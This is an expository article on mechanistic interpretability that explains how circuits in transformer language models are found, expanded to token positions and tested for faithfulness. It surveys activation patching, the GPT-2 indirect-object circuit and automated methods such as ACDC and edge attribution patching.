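# Expanding coarse circuits in language models back to tokens and edges

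## How circuits are defined, found and summarised

A circuit is a small part of a neural network's computation that researchers think produces one behaviour, such as choosing the right name to end a sentence. Finding circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms people can follow. Papers usually report a circuit as a summary diagram. The diagram may show a component once even though it runs at every word of the prompt, and an arrow may represent an average over hundreds of prompts. Expanding a circuit means turning the summary back into the separate computations it represents on a given prompt. Any test of the circuit depends on this step, because the network runs only the separate computations.

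### The network as a graph

A transformer language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a vector, which is the initial value of the residual stream, a running total kept at each token position. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability papers, describes the next stage as a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. Both kinds of layer read from the stream through a linear projection and add their result back to it.

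An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head forms a query vector and compares it with the key vectors from that position and all earlier ones. It then combines the value vectors from those positions, weighting each by how well its key matches the query. Heads are the only parts of the model that move information between positions. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block transforms the stream at each position separately. The model finally converts the stream at the last position into logits, which are raw scores for each token in the vocabulary, with higher scores for more probable tokens.

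Since every component adds to the stream and every later component reads the sum, the model can be drawn as a computation graph whose nodes are components. An edge connects two components wherever the output of the first enters the input of the second, and it may skip any number of layers. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, counts 158 nodes for GPT-2 small, the 2019 model in which researchers worked out many of the early circuits: 144 heads (twelve in each of twelve layers), twelve MLP blocks, the token input and the logits. The graph has 32,491 edges. A head takes separate inputs for its query, key and value, so it receives three edges from every earlier node. Heads in the first layer have one earlier node, the token input, and each further layer adds thirteen. The 144 heads therefore receive 31,320 edges, the MLP blocks 1,014 and the logits 157.

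The component graph does not distinguish between token positions. The token-level graph gives every component a separate copy at each position of one prompt. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) repeats the ordinary edges at each position and adds cross-position edges of three types (query, key and value) between copies of the same head at different positions. The size of the graph therefore depends on the length of the prompt. For GPT-2 small, on sentences in which the model has to pick one of two names, the graph averages about 593,000 edges when the correct name comes first and about 585,000 when it comes second, roughly eighteen times as many as the component graph. For Llama-3-8B, the same sentences give more than 25 million edges.

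A component graph is smaller than a token-level graph, and it also omits the positions where a head reads and writes. Suppose a head at the end of a sentence fetches the name "Mary" from the second word. The token-level graph shows this as an edge between two nodes, while the component graph includes it within a single node.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the granularity of the graph as a choice that depends on how detailed an explanation the researcher wants; the nodes could equally be single neurons. Given a graph, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, define a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, define it more cautiously as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial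 fraction of the model's performance on a task, and they note that the resulting subgraph depends on how researchers draw the graph, select the edges and measure success. This dependence is easy to forget when papers refer to "the" circuit for a task.

### Activation patching

The standard tool for finding out what a node or edge contributes is activation patching. An activation is the vector that a component outputs on a particular run, and patching swaps it for the corresponding vector from a run on a different prompt. Wang and colleagues studied prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. A suitable counterfactual prompt changes one word: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". Now the answer is "John". The procedure, with invented figures, goes like this:

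1. Clean run. Run the model on the original prompt and note the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Say it is +3.5.
2. Counterfactual run. Run the model on the changed prompt and store all its activations. The model now favours "John", and the same subtraction gives perhaps −3.5.
3. Patched run. Run the original prompt again, but overwrite the output of one chosen node with its stored value. Everything downstream recomputes from there.
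4. Compare. If the patched run gives +1.5, the patch has changed the logit difference by −2.0.

The change in step 4 is the node's indirect effect, M(x | e = e<sub>x′</sub>) − M(x), where M is the logit difference, x the clean prompt, x′ the counterfactual prompt and e the node or edge under test. The effect is "indirect" because the change of prompt affects the output only through e. Patching a node changes what all later components receive from it, while patching an edge changes what only one of them receives. Path patching extends edge patching to chosen routes through the graph.

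Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 prompts of this kind. The mean logit difference was 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases.

Patching can only reveal components that handle what differs between the two prompts. Both sentences above need a name at the end, so a head that only signals "a name comes next" behaves the same in both, and patching it has no effect. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) advise making small changes to the prompt when exploring a model and varying it widely when confirming a finished circuit.

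The results can also depend on the direction of the swap. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) reverse it by restoring clean activations inside a counterfactual run and measuring how much of the right answer comes back. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising, and the procedure above noising. Denoising shows which activations are enough to restore the behaviour, while noising shows which ones the behaviour needs. The two can disagree when a component depends on two others, A and B. If it needs both, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If either is enough, noising only A leaves the output unchanged because B is still intact. Redundant heads like these occur in transformers, and a search that patches one part at a time will underestimate their importance.

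Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most as a metric. The final residual stream is a sum, so a component that adds one unit in favour of "Mary" adds roughly one unit whatever the other components do. By contrast, the same two-logit increase can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the baseline. The logit difference is also unaffected by anything that boosts both names equally. However, if the model favours the wrong name, a patch that simply damages the model will pull that name down and raise the logit difference without restoring anything. Some researchers prefer the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions over the whole vocabulary differ.

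To get from single patches to a circuit, researchers remove the parts of the model that turn out not to matter. Conmy and colleagues' ACDC algorithm starts at the logits and works back towards the input. At each node, it cuts the incoming edges one by one, feeding the node the counterfactual activation instead, and keeps a cut if the KL divergence from the full model grows by less than a fixed threshold. On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. Testing each edge separately is slow, so many later methods instead rank edges by attribution scores, which are gradient-based estimates of the indirect effect.

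### What replaces an ablated activation

Patching in a counterfactual activation is one form of ablation, which means replacing an activation to remove the information it carried. Researchers mostly use one of three replacement values.

Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. It needs no second prompt, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the average activation as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy and used mean ablation, which substitutes the average activation over a reference set of prompts. Averaging removes information that varies across the set. Their reference set used the same sentence templates with three unrelated names, so the average preserves the grammar of the sentence but not the repetition of one name. Resample ablation takes the activation from a single run on another prompt, usually the counterfactual,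 so it at least inserts a value that the model produces.

The choice of ablation can decide which edges belong to the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show this on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which outputs the proportion of x's so far at each position. The model uses one edge, from the input to an attention head, only for token positions, which are the same in every prompt. Resampling preserves this information, so the circuit can omit the edge, but zeroing destroys it, so the circuit must then include the edge. Conmy and colleagues had tested three search algorithms that resample against the circuit that zeroing requires, and none recovered it fully. When Miller and colleagues matched the reference circuit to the ablation and had all three algorithms work on edges, all three recovered it perfectly.

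### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three standards for a finished circuit. Here M is the full model, C is the circuit, and F(C) is the average logit difference that remains after ablating everything outside C.

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small. The circuit on its own does the task about as well as the model.
- Completeness: for every subset K of C, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small. Circuit and model stay alike when both lose the same parts.
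- Minimality: for every node v in C there is some subset K of the other nodes for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. Each node makes a difference in at least one setting.

Their toy example shows why faithfulness alone is not enough. Suppose a model has two identical chains of components, C₁ and C₂, that run in parallel, and answers correctly if either chain works. C₁ alone is faithful but leaves out half of the mechanism. The completeness test detects this when K = C₁, because removing K leaves nothing in the circuit while the model still answers through C₂. The union of the two chains is complete. It is also minimal, because deleting a node v from C₁ breaks the circuit if C₂ is removed first, even though it has no effect while C₂ is intact. The definition allows a free choice of K to cover cases like this.

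Completeness is hard to check because the number of subsets doubles with each added node, and Wang and colleagues could only sample them. Much of the literature tests only faithfulness. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically claim to have found a sufficient collection of components but do not claim that it is the smallest.

Faithfulness can be scored in several ways. A common score is the percentage of the logit difference recovered, 100 × F(C)/F(M), which can exceed 100 or fall below zero. Khadka uses the KL divergence to compute f = 1 − KL/KL<sub>cut</sub>, where KL<sub>cut</sub> is the divergence after cutting every edge. A perfect match scores 1 and an empty circuit scores 0.

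### Four kinds of summary, and how to undo them

A graph of 593,000 edges is too large for a person to read, and the graph differs from prompt to prompt. Researchers therefore condense these graphs in four ways.

| Merged | A unit of the coarse circuit | What it stands for on one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Token positions | An edge between two components | A copy of that edge at every position |
| Prompts | An edge with an average score over a dataset | The corresponding edge in that prompt |
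| Edges | A component | All the edges that leave it |
| Features | A group of features | Every feature in the group, with its edges |

Features are learned directions or units inside a component, which researchers hope to interpret more easily than the whole component. A group of features that acts as a single node is called a supernode. Prompts are simple to merge only if they line up token for token. Often they don't. For example, "war" and "Black Plague" fill the same slot with different numbers of tokens, so some methods replace position numbers with a schema, an ordered list of labelled spans. Even when prompts line up, scores of opposite sign on different prompts can cancel, as Haklay and colleagues note from earlier work, so an edge that matters on many single prompts may average out near zero. Merging edges into components can make a circuit look more faithful than its selected edges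 are. A head may enter the circuit because of one edge to one later head, but a test that works by components preserves every edge leaving that head. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this source-level evaluation and contrast it with edge-level evaluation, which preserves only the selected edges. Most automated circuits in the 32,000-edge graph merge both positions and prompts.

Expansion reverses the merging. If f<sub>x</sub>(u) is the set of token-level nodes or edges that a coarse unit u stands for on prompt x, the expanded circuit C<sub>x</sub> is the union of f<sub>x</sub>(u) over all units u in the coarse circuit. Haklay and colleagues state their rule in essentially this form. Expansion cannot recover the individual terms of a summed effect. Suppose an edge on a sixteen-token prompt has an effect of 5 at one position and none at the other fifteen. The sum is 5, so the edge enters the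 circuit and expansion includes all sixteen copies. If the effects are instead +5 at one position, −5 at another and zero elsewhere, the sum is zero, so the edge is left out and expansion restores neither copy.

When a coarse circuit is expanded, we need to check whether the expanded version reproduces the behaviour once everything outside it is ablated, and whether it includes parts that don't contribute. Conmy and colleagues ask similar questions of search algorithms: whether they find the subgraph that implements the behaviour, and whether they leave out components that take no part in it. A good result on one check tells us little about the other. The full model reproduces its own behaviour perfectly because it contains every edge, and including fifteen copies of an edge that have no effect does not lower faithfulness. Copies that do have an effect can even raise it, by letting through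 signal from the clean prompt that the coarse circuit was never meant to explain. Miller and colleagues ask that the test match the claim, so a circuit of edges should be tested by ablating edges, and a circuit that names positions by ablating at specific positions.

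## Testing the hand-drawn indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 token by token

Wang and colleagues' 2022 diagram of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small includes token positions, which most circuit diagrams leave out. It marks where in the sentence each attention head acts, so a reader can work out which token-level nodes that head represents on a given prompt. Miller and colleagues describe the circuit as the most studied in a language model. Several groups had retested it by 2024, and their scores depended heavily on how they isolated the circuit from the rest of the model.

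### The task and the 26 heads

The task is indirect object identification. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", Mary is the indirect object (IO) and John is the subject, who appears at positions S1 and S2. S1+1 is the token just after the first "John", and End is the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. A person could solve the task by listing the names, removing the one that occurs twice and giving the other. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 attention heads carry out roughly this procedure. The table lists the heads by class; head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

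| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends mainly to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 | S1 | Copies the subject's identity one token forward |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 | Signals that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | S1+1 | Gives the same signal, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | End | S2 | Turns the name movers' attention away from the subject |
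| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | End | IO | Copies the name it attends to into the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | End | IO | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | End | Varies | Replaces the name movers if they are ablated |

The evidence for these roles is strongest for the name movers. On average, they place 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. When Wang and colleagues passed name tokens through the weights of these three heads, the same name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

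The S-inhibition heads carry two signals about the subject, one for its name and one for where it first appeared. To separate them, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from sentences in which they had changed one signal or both. The resulting logit difference was close to 2.31P + 0.99T. Here P is 1 if the position signal is intact and −1 if it is inverted, and T is 1, 0 or −1 for an intact, unrelated or inverted name signal. Position therefore affects the logit difference more than twice as much as the name does. Inverting the position signal alone brought the logit difference down to −0.99, which means the model preferred the wrong name. Lengthening the start of the sentence made no difference as long as the distance between S1 and S2 stayed the same, so the position signal seems to encode that distance.

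Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident. They ablated all three name movers at once, expecting the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over. Excluding heads already assigned to another class, they added the eight with the largest direct effect after the ablation. Half of these behave much like ordinary name movers, and the rest are a mixed group.

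### Path patching

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the logits with path patching, which measures how much one head (the sender) affects a later component (the receiver) without help from any other head. With S-inhibition head 8.6 as the sender and the name movers' queries as the receiver, it works like this:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a version with three unrelated names, and store the activations from both runs.
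2. Run the original prompt again, but give head 8.6 its output from the three-name prompt and hold every other head at its original output. The MLP blocks recompute.
3. Record the queries that the name movers would form from this altered residual stream.
4. Run the original prompt once more with those queries inserted. Let everything after them recompute, and compare the logit difference with that of the normal run.

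They averaged the result over more than 200 pairs of prompts. They first patched the direct paths from heads at End to the logits, which lowered the logit difference for the name movers and raised it for the negative name movers. They then traced the name movers' queries back to the S-inhibition heads, the values those heads read at S2 back to duplicate token and induction heads, and the induction heads' keys at S1+1 back to the previous token heads.

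Because step 2 recomputes the MLP blocks, each arrow in the finished diagram represents both the direct connection between two heads and every route through the MLP blocks between them. For example, there are three MLP blocks between heads 5.5 and 8.6, and a route can go through or skip each one, so the arrow between these heads represents eight routes.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, turned the technique into a general test for any set of complete paths from input to output. They start from a network with two layers, f<sub>0</sub> and f<sub>1</sub>, each of which adds its result to its input. The output is

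f<sub>1</sub>(f<sub>0</sub>(x) + x) + f<sub>0</sub>(x) + x.

The input x occurs four times, once for each path: through both layers, through either one alone, or through neither. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give each occurrence its own copy of the input, an operation they call Treeify:

G<sub>T</sub>(x<sub>0</sub>, x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, x<sub>3</sub>) = f<sub>1</sub>(f<sub>0</sub>(x<sub>3</sub>) + x<sub>2</sub>) + f<sub>0</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>) + x<sub>0</sub>.

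To test a claim that the path through both layers is unimportant, a researcher can set x<sub>3</sub> to the counterfactual input, leave the other three copies alone and check whether the output changes. An ordinary graph does not allow this test, because changing the output of f<sub>0</sub> would affect two paths at once.

The drawback is that the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. A third layer would double the number to eight, and a fourth would double it again to sixteen. In GPT-2 small, a path can enter any of the twelve heads in a layer or skip them all, and then enter or skip the MLP block, which gives 26 options per layer. Over twelve layers that makes 26<sup>12</sup>, or about 9.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> paths, without separating queries, keys and values or token positions. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues keep the computation manageable by feeding the same counterfactual input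 to every unimportant path, so that repeated terms can be computed once and stored. Miller and colleagues left path-level tests out of their experiments because these are often intractable.

To score a hypothesis, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues take the average difference between the model's output and its output with all unimportant paths patched, divide it by the average difference when every path is patched, and subtract the result from 1. They applied this score to induction, which means continuing "[A][B] … [A]" with "[B]", in a small two-layer attention-only model. In the textbook account, a previous token head marks [B] as the token that follows [A], and an induction head at the second [A] uses that mark to find [B]. The paths in this account explained only 28.2% of the effect. Letting all the first-layer heads carry information from the few positions the account names raised the figure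 to 48.6%, and using a window of three recent tokens instead of one raised it to 55.2%. One of the induction heads also tends to repeat earlier tokens regardless of what came before them, and adding the paths for this behavior raised the figure to 73.5%. The textbook account included the right heads but omitted many of the routes and positions they use.

*The Same But Different* (2024), a comparison of models trained in different languages, describes path patching as the most widely accepted technique in mechanistic interpretability, but adds that path patching alone only identifies important heads.

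### From the diagram to one prompt

In the fourteen-token example sentence, IO is token 2, S1 is token 4, S1+1 is token 5, S2 is token 10 and End is token 14. Name mover 9.9 expands to the pair (9.9, 14), and induction head 5.5 expands to (5.5, 10). If the sentence begins "When John and Mary" instead, S1 moves to token 2 and the previous token heads act at token 3. Each of the circuit's 26 heads acts at one position, so the expanded circuit contains 26 of the 144 × 14 = 2,016 head-and-position pairs, or 1.3%. Wang and colleagues give 1.1% for their dataset, where the sentences are a little longer on average.

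They tested the circuit by replacing all pairs outside it with their mean activations over the three-name prompts. They calculated these means separately for each of their fifteen sentence templates, since the same position can hold a verb in one template and a name in another. The isolated circuit kept a logit difference of about 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56.

The 87% figure covers more of the model than the diagram shows. For one thing, Wang and colleagues left every MLP block intact at every position, so the figure is the score of 26 heads together with the model's twelve MLP blocks. Ablating the blocks one at a time did little harm, except for the first, but ablating the other eleven together lowered the logit difference to −1.1.

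The test also worked on nodes rather than on the diagram's arrows, so it preserved connections between circuit heads that the diagram leaves out. By a rough count from the table above, 290 pairs of circuit heads can influence each other, excluding pairs in the same layer and pairs in which information would have to travel backwards in the sentence. The four links between classes (previous token to induction, duplicate token and induction to S-inhibition, and S-inhibition to all three kinds of name mover) account for at most 88 of these pairs. The node test leaves the other 200 or so open, much as source-level evaluation does. Each head also keeps its whole attention pattern, so name mover 9.9 can read from "store" as freely as from "Mary".

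Wang and colleagues knew that matching the model's logit difference was weak evidence for a circuit. They built a simpler circuit of thirteen heads that left out the negative and backup name movers and the less clear-cut duplicate token and induction heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46. But the smaller circuit did badly on completeness, while the larger one stayed close to the model when they removed heads at random or by class. A greedy search still found sets of heads whose removal made the larger circuit and the model differ by as much as 3.09. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what was missing.

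They had more success using the circuit to predict mistakes. If the model finds the subject by looking for a repeated name, repeating the other name should confuse it. When they added sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model wrongly preferred the subject 23% of the time, compared with only 0.4% when they mentioned the subject a third time instead. They concede that someone could have guessed this weakness without the circuit, but the result does support duplicate detection as part of the mechanism.

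### Six choices in an ablation test

Miller and colleagues took up the mismatch between the edges in the diagram and the nodes in the test. They break an ablation test down into six choices:

| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity of the graph | Heads and MLP blocks, separate query, key and value inputs, neurons, features | Heads |
| Part to ablate | Node, edge or whole path | Node |
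| Replacement value | Another prompt's activation, mean, zero, noise | Mean |
| Token positions | All, or those the circuit specifies | Specified |
| Direction | Destroy the clean signal, or restore it in a counterfactual run | Destroy |
| Set to act on | The circuit, or everything else | Everything else |

The last two choices interact. Restoring the circuit's clean activations in a counterfactual run and ablating everything else in a clean run both test whether the circuit is sufficient. With restoration, however, the clean signal can also travel through edges outside the circuit after it leaves the restored nodes. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same six choices.

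They then varied three of the choices on the indirect-object circuit. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the recovered logit difference substantially. When they ablated edges, used mean values and kept to the positions that Wang and colleagues specify, the median was well over 100% and the average was close to 150%. This test follows the diagram most closely, so the overshoot is a problem. The connections that the diagram leaves out must, on balance, reduce the logit difference, and a circuit that overshoots by half is not reproducing the model. Ignoring the specified positions gave consistently lower scores. Using activations from single three-name prompts instead of means also lowered the scores, although this drop was statistically significant only for nodes.

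Scores also rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute each mean. Wang and colleagues had used only about seven per template, and an average over so few may still reflect the particular names in them. Prompts that mention the subject first scored higher than those that mention the indirect object first.

The averaging method also changes the result. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's average logit difference by the model's average. Miller and colleagues also calculated a percentage for each prompt and averaged those. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model's logit differences on two prompts are 5 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 4 and 1.5. The model and the circuit both average 2.75, so the first method gives 100%. The percentages for each prompt are 80% and 300%, so the second method gives 190%. On the real data, the second method also gave much higher figures.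 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had already warned that Wang and colleagues' measure lets errors in opposite directions cancel.

The results for single prompts show that this happens. Even in the original kind of test, with nodes, means and specified positions, the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the results) reached 50%. On a few prompts, the recovered logit difference was tens of thousands of percent. These values probably come from prompts on which the full model barely prefers either name, so the calculation divides by a number close to zero. The wide interquartile range is harder to dismiss as an artifact of this division. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts.

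Positions had the opposite effect in a second circuit, which Heimersheim and Janiak described in 2023. This circuit, in a four-layer attention-only model, completes docstrings, the notes inside a Python function that describe its arguments. If a function takes the arguments "file", "run" and "client", and the docstring has covered the first two, the model should write "client" next. Heimersheim and Janiak drew the circuit with edges and positions but tested it by nodes, keeping every position of each circuit head. The isolated circuit answered 58% of prompts correctly, compared with 56% for the full model.

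When Miller and colleagues restricted the circuit to its stated positions, the score fell sharply, whether they ablated nodes or edges. They infer that its heads contribute significantly at positions missing from the diagram. The original score thus depended on token-level copies that were never claimed to be part of the mechanism. The replacement value mattered here too, as the edge-level circuit scored far better with means than with activations from other prompts. Miller and colleagues think that Heimersheim and Janiak would have trusted their own circuit less after an edge-level test with resampled values, and more after one with means.

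### Statistical tests and worst cases

A faithfulness score is hard to judge without something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, wrote three strict statistical tests for a circuit:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should outscore the full model about as often as the model outscores the circuit. They allowed a deviation of ten percentage points from one half.
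- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the rest of the model's score on a prompt should tell us nothing about the full model's score on it.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should change its score more than removing most useless edges would. Since nobody knows in advance which edges are useless, they added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those. A circuit edge had to outdo 90% of them.

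The tests covered six circuits. Two came from tiny transformers compiled from known programs, and both passed all three tests. An induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, and the docstring circuit passed only minimality. The indirect-object circuit failed all three, as did GPT-2 small's greater-than circuit, which completes a range of years.

Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with random ones. Although the indirect-object circuit failed the strict tests, it was more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so it is not arbitrary. They could remove about 20% of its edges, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little loss of faithfulness. As they removed more edges from the indirect-object circuit, its faithfulness moved up and down, perhaps because some of its heads make the right answer less likely.

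One result from Shi and colleagues is a reason not to judge a circuit by how much damage its removal does. When they replaced activations with counterfactual ones, ablating the whole model did less damage than ablating only the indirect-object circuit. This did not happen when they used zeros instead. All of their results concern a coarser version of the circuit than the original diagram, because they used Conmy and colleagues' experimental setup, which does not distinguish token positions. The results show that some of the component-level edges are unnecessary, but not whether the token positions in the diagram are right.

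A circuit can perform well on average over a dataset and still fail on some inputs, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the inputs on which circuits perform worst in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*. They paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 counterfactual prompts and computed the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's output for all million pairs.

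| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

Many of the indirect-object prompts on which the circuit did worst involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active only in such contexts. Their dataset had just eight objects, so other objects may cause failures too. In seven of the ten worst docstring cases, the replacement activations came from the same counterfactual prompt, whose argument "file" leaked into the answer. The greater-than circuit performed best, and its most likely answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

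These figures come from a harder test than the one Wang and colleagues used. The KL divergence includes predictions for tokens other than the two names, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also let the counterfactual prompt mention a different place and object, which the original pairs kept fixed. A circuit for choosing between two names could therefore fail by losing track of the object, even if it chose the right name. The failures on the romantic prompts still matter, because those prompts come from the task's own templates and the failures follow a pattern.

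Later research has kept much of the original account but changed how people test it. Haklay and colleagues found circuits for the same task automatically, with token positions included. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the name movers and S-inhibition heads as its reference point for GPT-2 small. It reports that the model gets 79.7% of the paper's prompts right, compared with 99.3% in Wang and colleagues' study. The two figures may not measure the same thing, since the older one leaves out words other than the two names.

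## Automated circuits whose edge scores are summed over positions

Wang and colleagues worked out by hand where in the sentence each head acts. Most automated methods since then have dropped this information. They search the component graph, where each edge appears only once, and test or score each edge once for all its token-level copies. The resulting circuit is a list of edges without positions, so to run it on a prompt, researchers switch on every listed edge at every position.

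### ACDC

Conmy and colleagues' ACDC is a greedy algorithm that cuts any edge whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold. It never restores an edge, so it tests each one with all the earlier cuts in place. In the toy model with two identical chains, ACDC cuts the first chain it reaches because the other still works, then keeps the second because the output now depends on it. The resulting circuit is faithful but contains only half of the mechanism, and the order of the tests determines which half. Conmy and colleagues saw the order change their results in one experiment, and Bayat Makou and colleagues got different edges from repeated runs on the same task.

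Conmy and colleagues evaluated ACDC by treating circuits found by hand as correct. They counted how many of the known edges it kept, and how many other edges, over a range of thresholds. ACDC did better than two adapted pruning methods on the indirect-object and greater-than tasks and on one of two compiled transformers. The results were sensitive to the metric and the counterfactual data. For example, a task-specific metric worked well for docstrings, but the logit difference did worse than the KL divergence for indirect objects.

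To decide whether to remove an edge from the component graph, ACDC inserts the counterfactual activation at all positions at once, so the decision depends on the edge's joint effect across positions. ACDC could also run on the token-level graph, but testing each edge requires a run of the model, and for GPT-2 small that graph has about eighteen times as many edges.

### Edge attribution patching

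*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) replaced these separate tests with edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to approximate the indirect effect of every edge at once.

The derivation starts from the fact that a node v receives the sum of the outputs of earlier nodes. Patching the edge from u to v replaces one term of that sum, z<sub>u</sub>, with its value z′<sub>u</sub> on the counterfactual prompt. The input of v therefore shifts by z′<sub>u</sub> − z<sub>u</sub>. If the shift is small, the change in the metric M is roughly the shift times the slope of M:

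M(x | e = e<sub>x′</sub>) − M(x) ≈ (z′<sub>u</sub> − z<sub>u</sub>)ᵀ ∇<sub>v</sub>M(x).

The left side is the indirect effect of the edge. On the right, ∇<sub>v</sub>M(x) is the gradient of M with respect to the input of v on the clean run. The formula is a first-order Taylor expansion. Suppose the shift is (−1, 2) and the gradient is (0.5, −1). The score is then (−1 × 0.5) + (2 × −1) = −2.5, so patching the edge should lower the logit difference by about 2.5.

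Because the input of v is a sum, the gradient of M is the same with respect to every edge that enters v. One backward pass computes the gradients for all the nodes, so scoring all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small on a pair of prompts takes only that pass, one clean run and one counterfactual run.

In a real prompt, both z<sub>u</sub> and the gradient consist of one vector per token position. The score of a component-level edge adds up the products over positions t:

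g(u→v) = Σ<sub>t</sub> (z′<sub>u,t</sub> − z<sub>u,t</sub>)ᵀ ∇<sub>v,t</sub>M(x).

Each term estimates the effect of patching the edge at one position, and the sum estimates the effect of patching it at all positions together. The computation therefore produces a score for each position, then discards these scores by summing them. Syed and colleagues then rank the edges by absolute score, averaged over prompts, and keep the top k.

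They compared EAP with ACDC on the indirect-object, docstring and greater-than tasks, again treating hand-found circuits as correct. EAP recovered the known edges best on two of the tasks, and ACDC with the KL divergence did best on the other. EAP's success was surprising because its estimates were poor. On the docstring task, where the model is small enough to patch every edge, the estimated and measured effects were only weakly related (R² = 0.27), and the estimates tended to be about twice the measured effects. For the worst outliers, which came from edges leaving the embeddings, the effect levelled off as the activation moved towards its counterfactual value, so the initial slope exaggerated the full effect. Running EAP and then ACDC on the remaining edges gave better results on this task than EAP alone.

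### What integrated gradients add

A slope can also be too small. Suppose the metric is M(a) = min(a, 2.5), where a is 5 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one. Patching lowers M from 2.5 to 0, but M is flat at a = 5, so EAP gives a score of zero.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this with EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. If E and E′ are the token embeddings of the clean and counterfactual prompts, the score is

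(z′<sub>u</sub> − z<sub>u</sub>)ᵀ (1/m) Σ<sub>k=1…m</sub> ∇<sub>v</sub>M(E′ + (k/m)(E − E′)).

With m = 1, this is ordinary EAP. With m = 5, the toy example has points at a = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where the slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4 and the shift is −5, so the score is −2, much closer to the true effect of −2.5. Hanna and colleagues found that five steps were enough in practice. Blending the prompts also makes the KL divergence from the model's clean output usable as a metric. On the clean run, this divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero and EAP gives every edge a score of zero.

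Hanna and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small by building circuits backwards from the logits. At each step, they added the edge with the largest absolute score among those leading into a node already in the circuit. EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on all six tasks. The gap was about 0.1 on greater-than for small circuits and at least 0.2 on naming a capital's country. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges, partly because many of the heads it chose had no incoming edges. Pruning those heads left nothing of the 100-edge and 200-edge circuits. EAP also missed the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block, which the task depends on.

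EAP-IG's scores correlated better with the measured effects than EAP's, at above 0.8 on every task, and EAP-IG was better at picking out roughly the first fifty edges. Its estimation error was not consistently smaller, however. When logit difference was the metric, exact patching still gave much better indirect-object circuits than either gradient method. Its circuits quickly passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while those from both gradient methods levelled off around 0.6.

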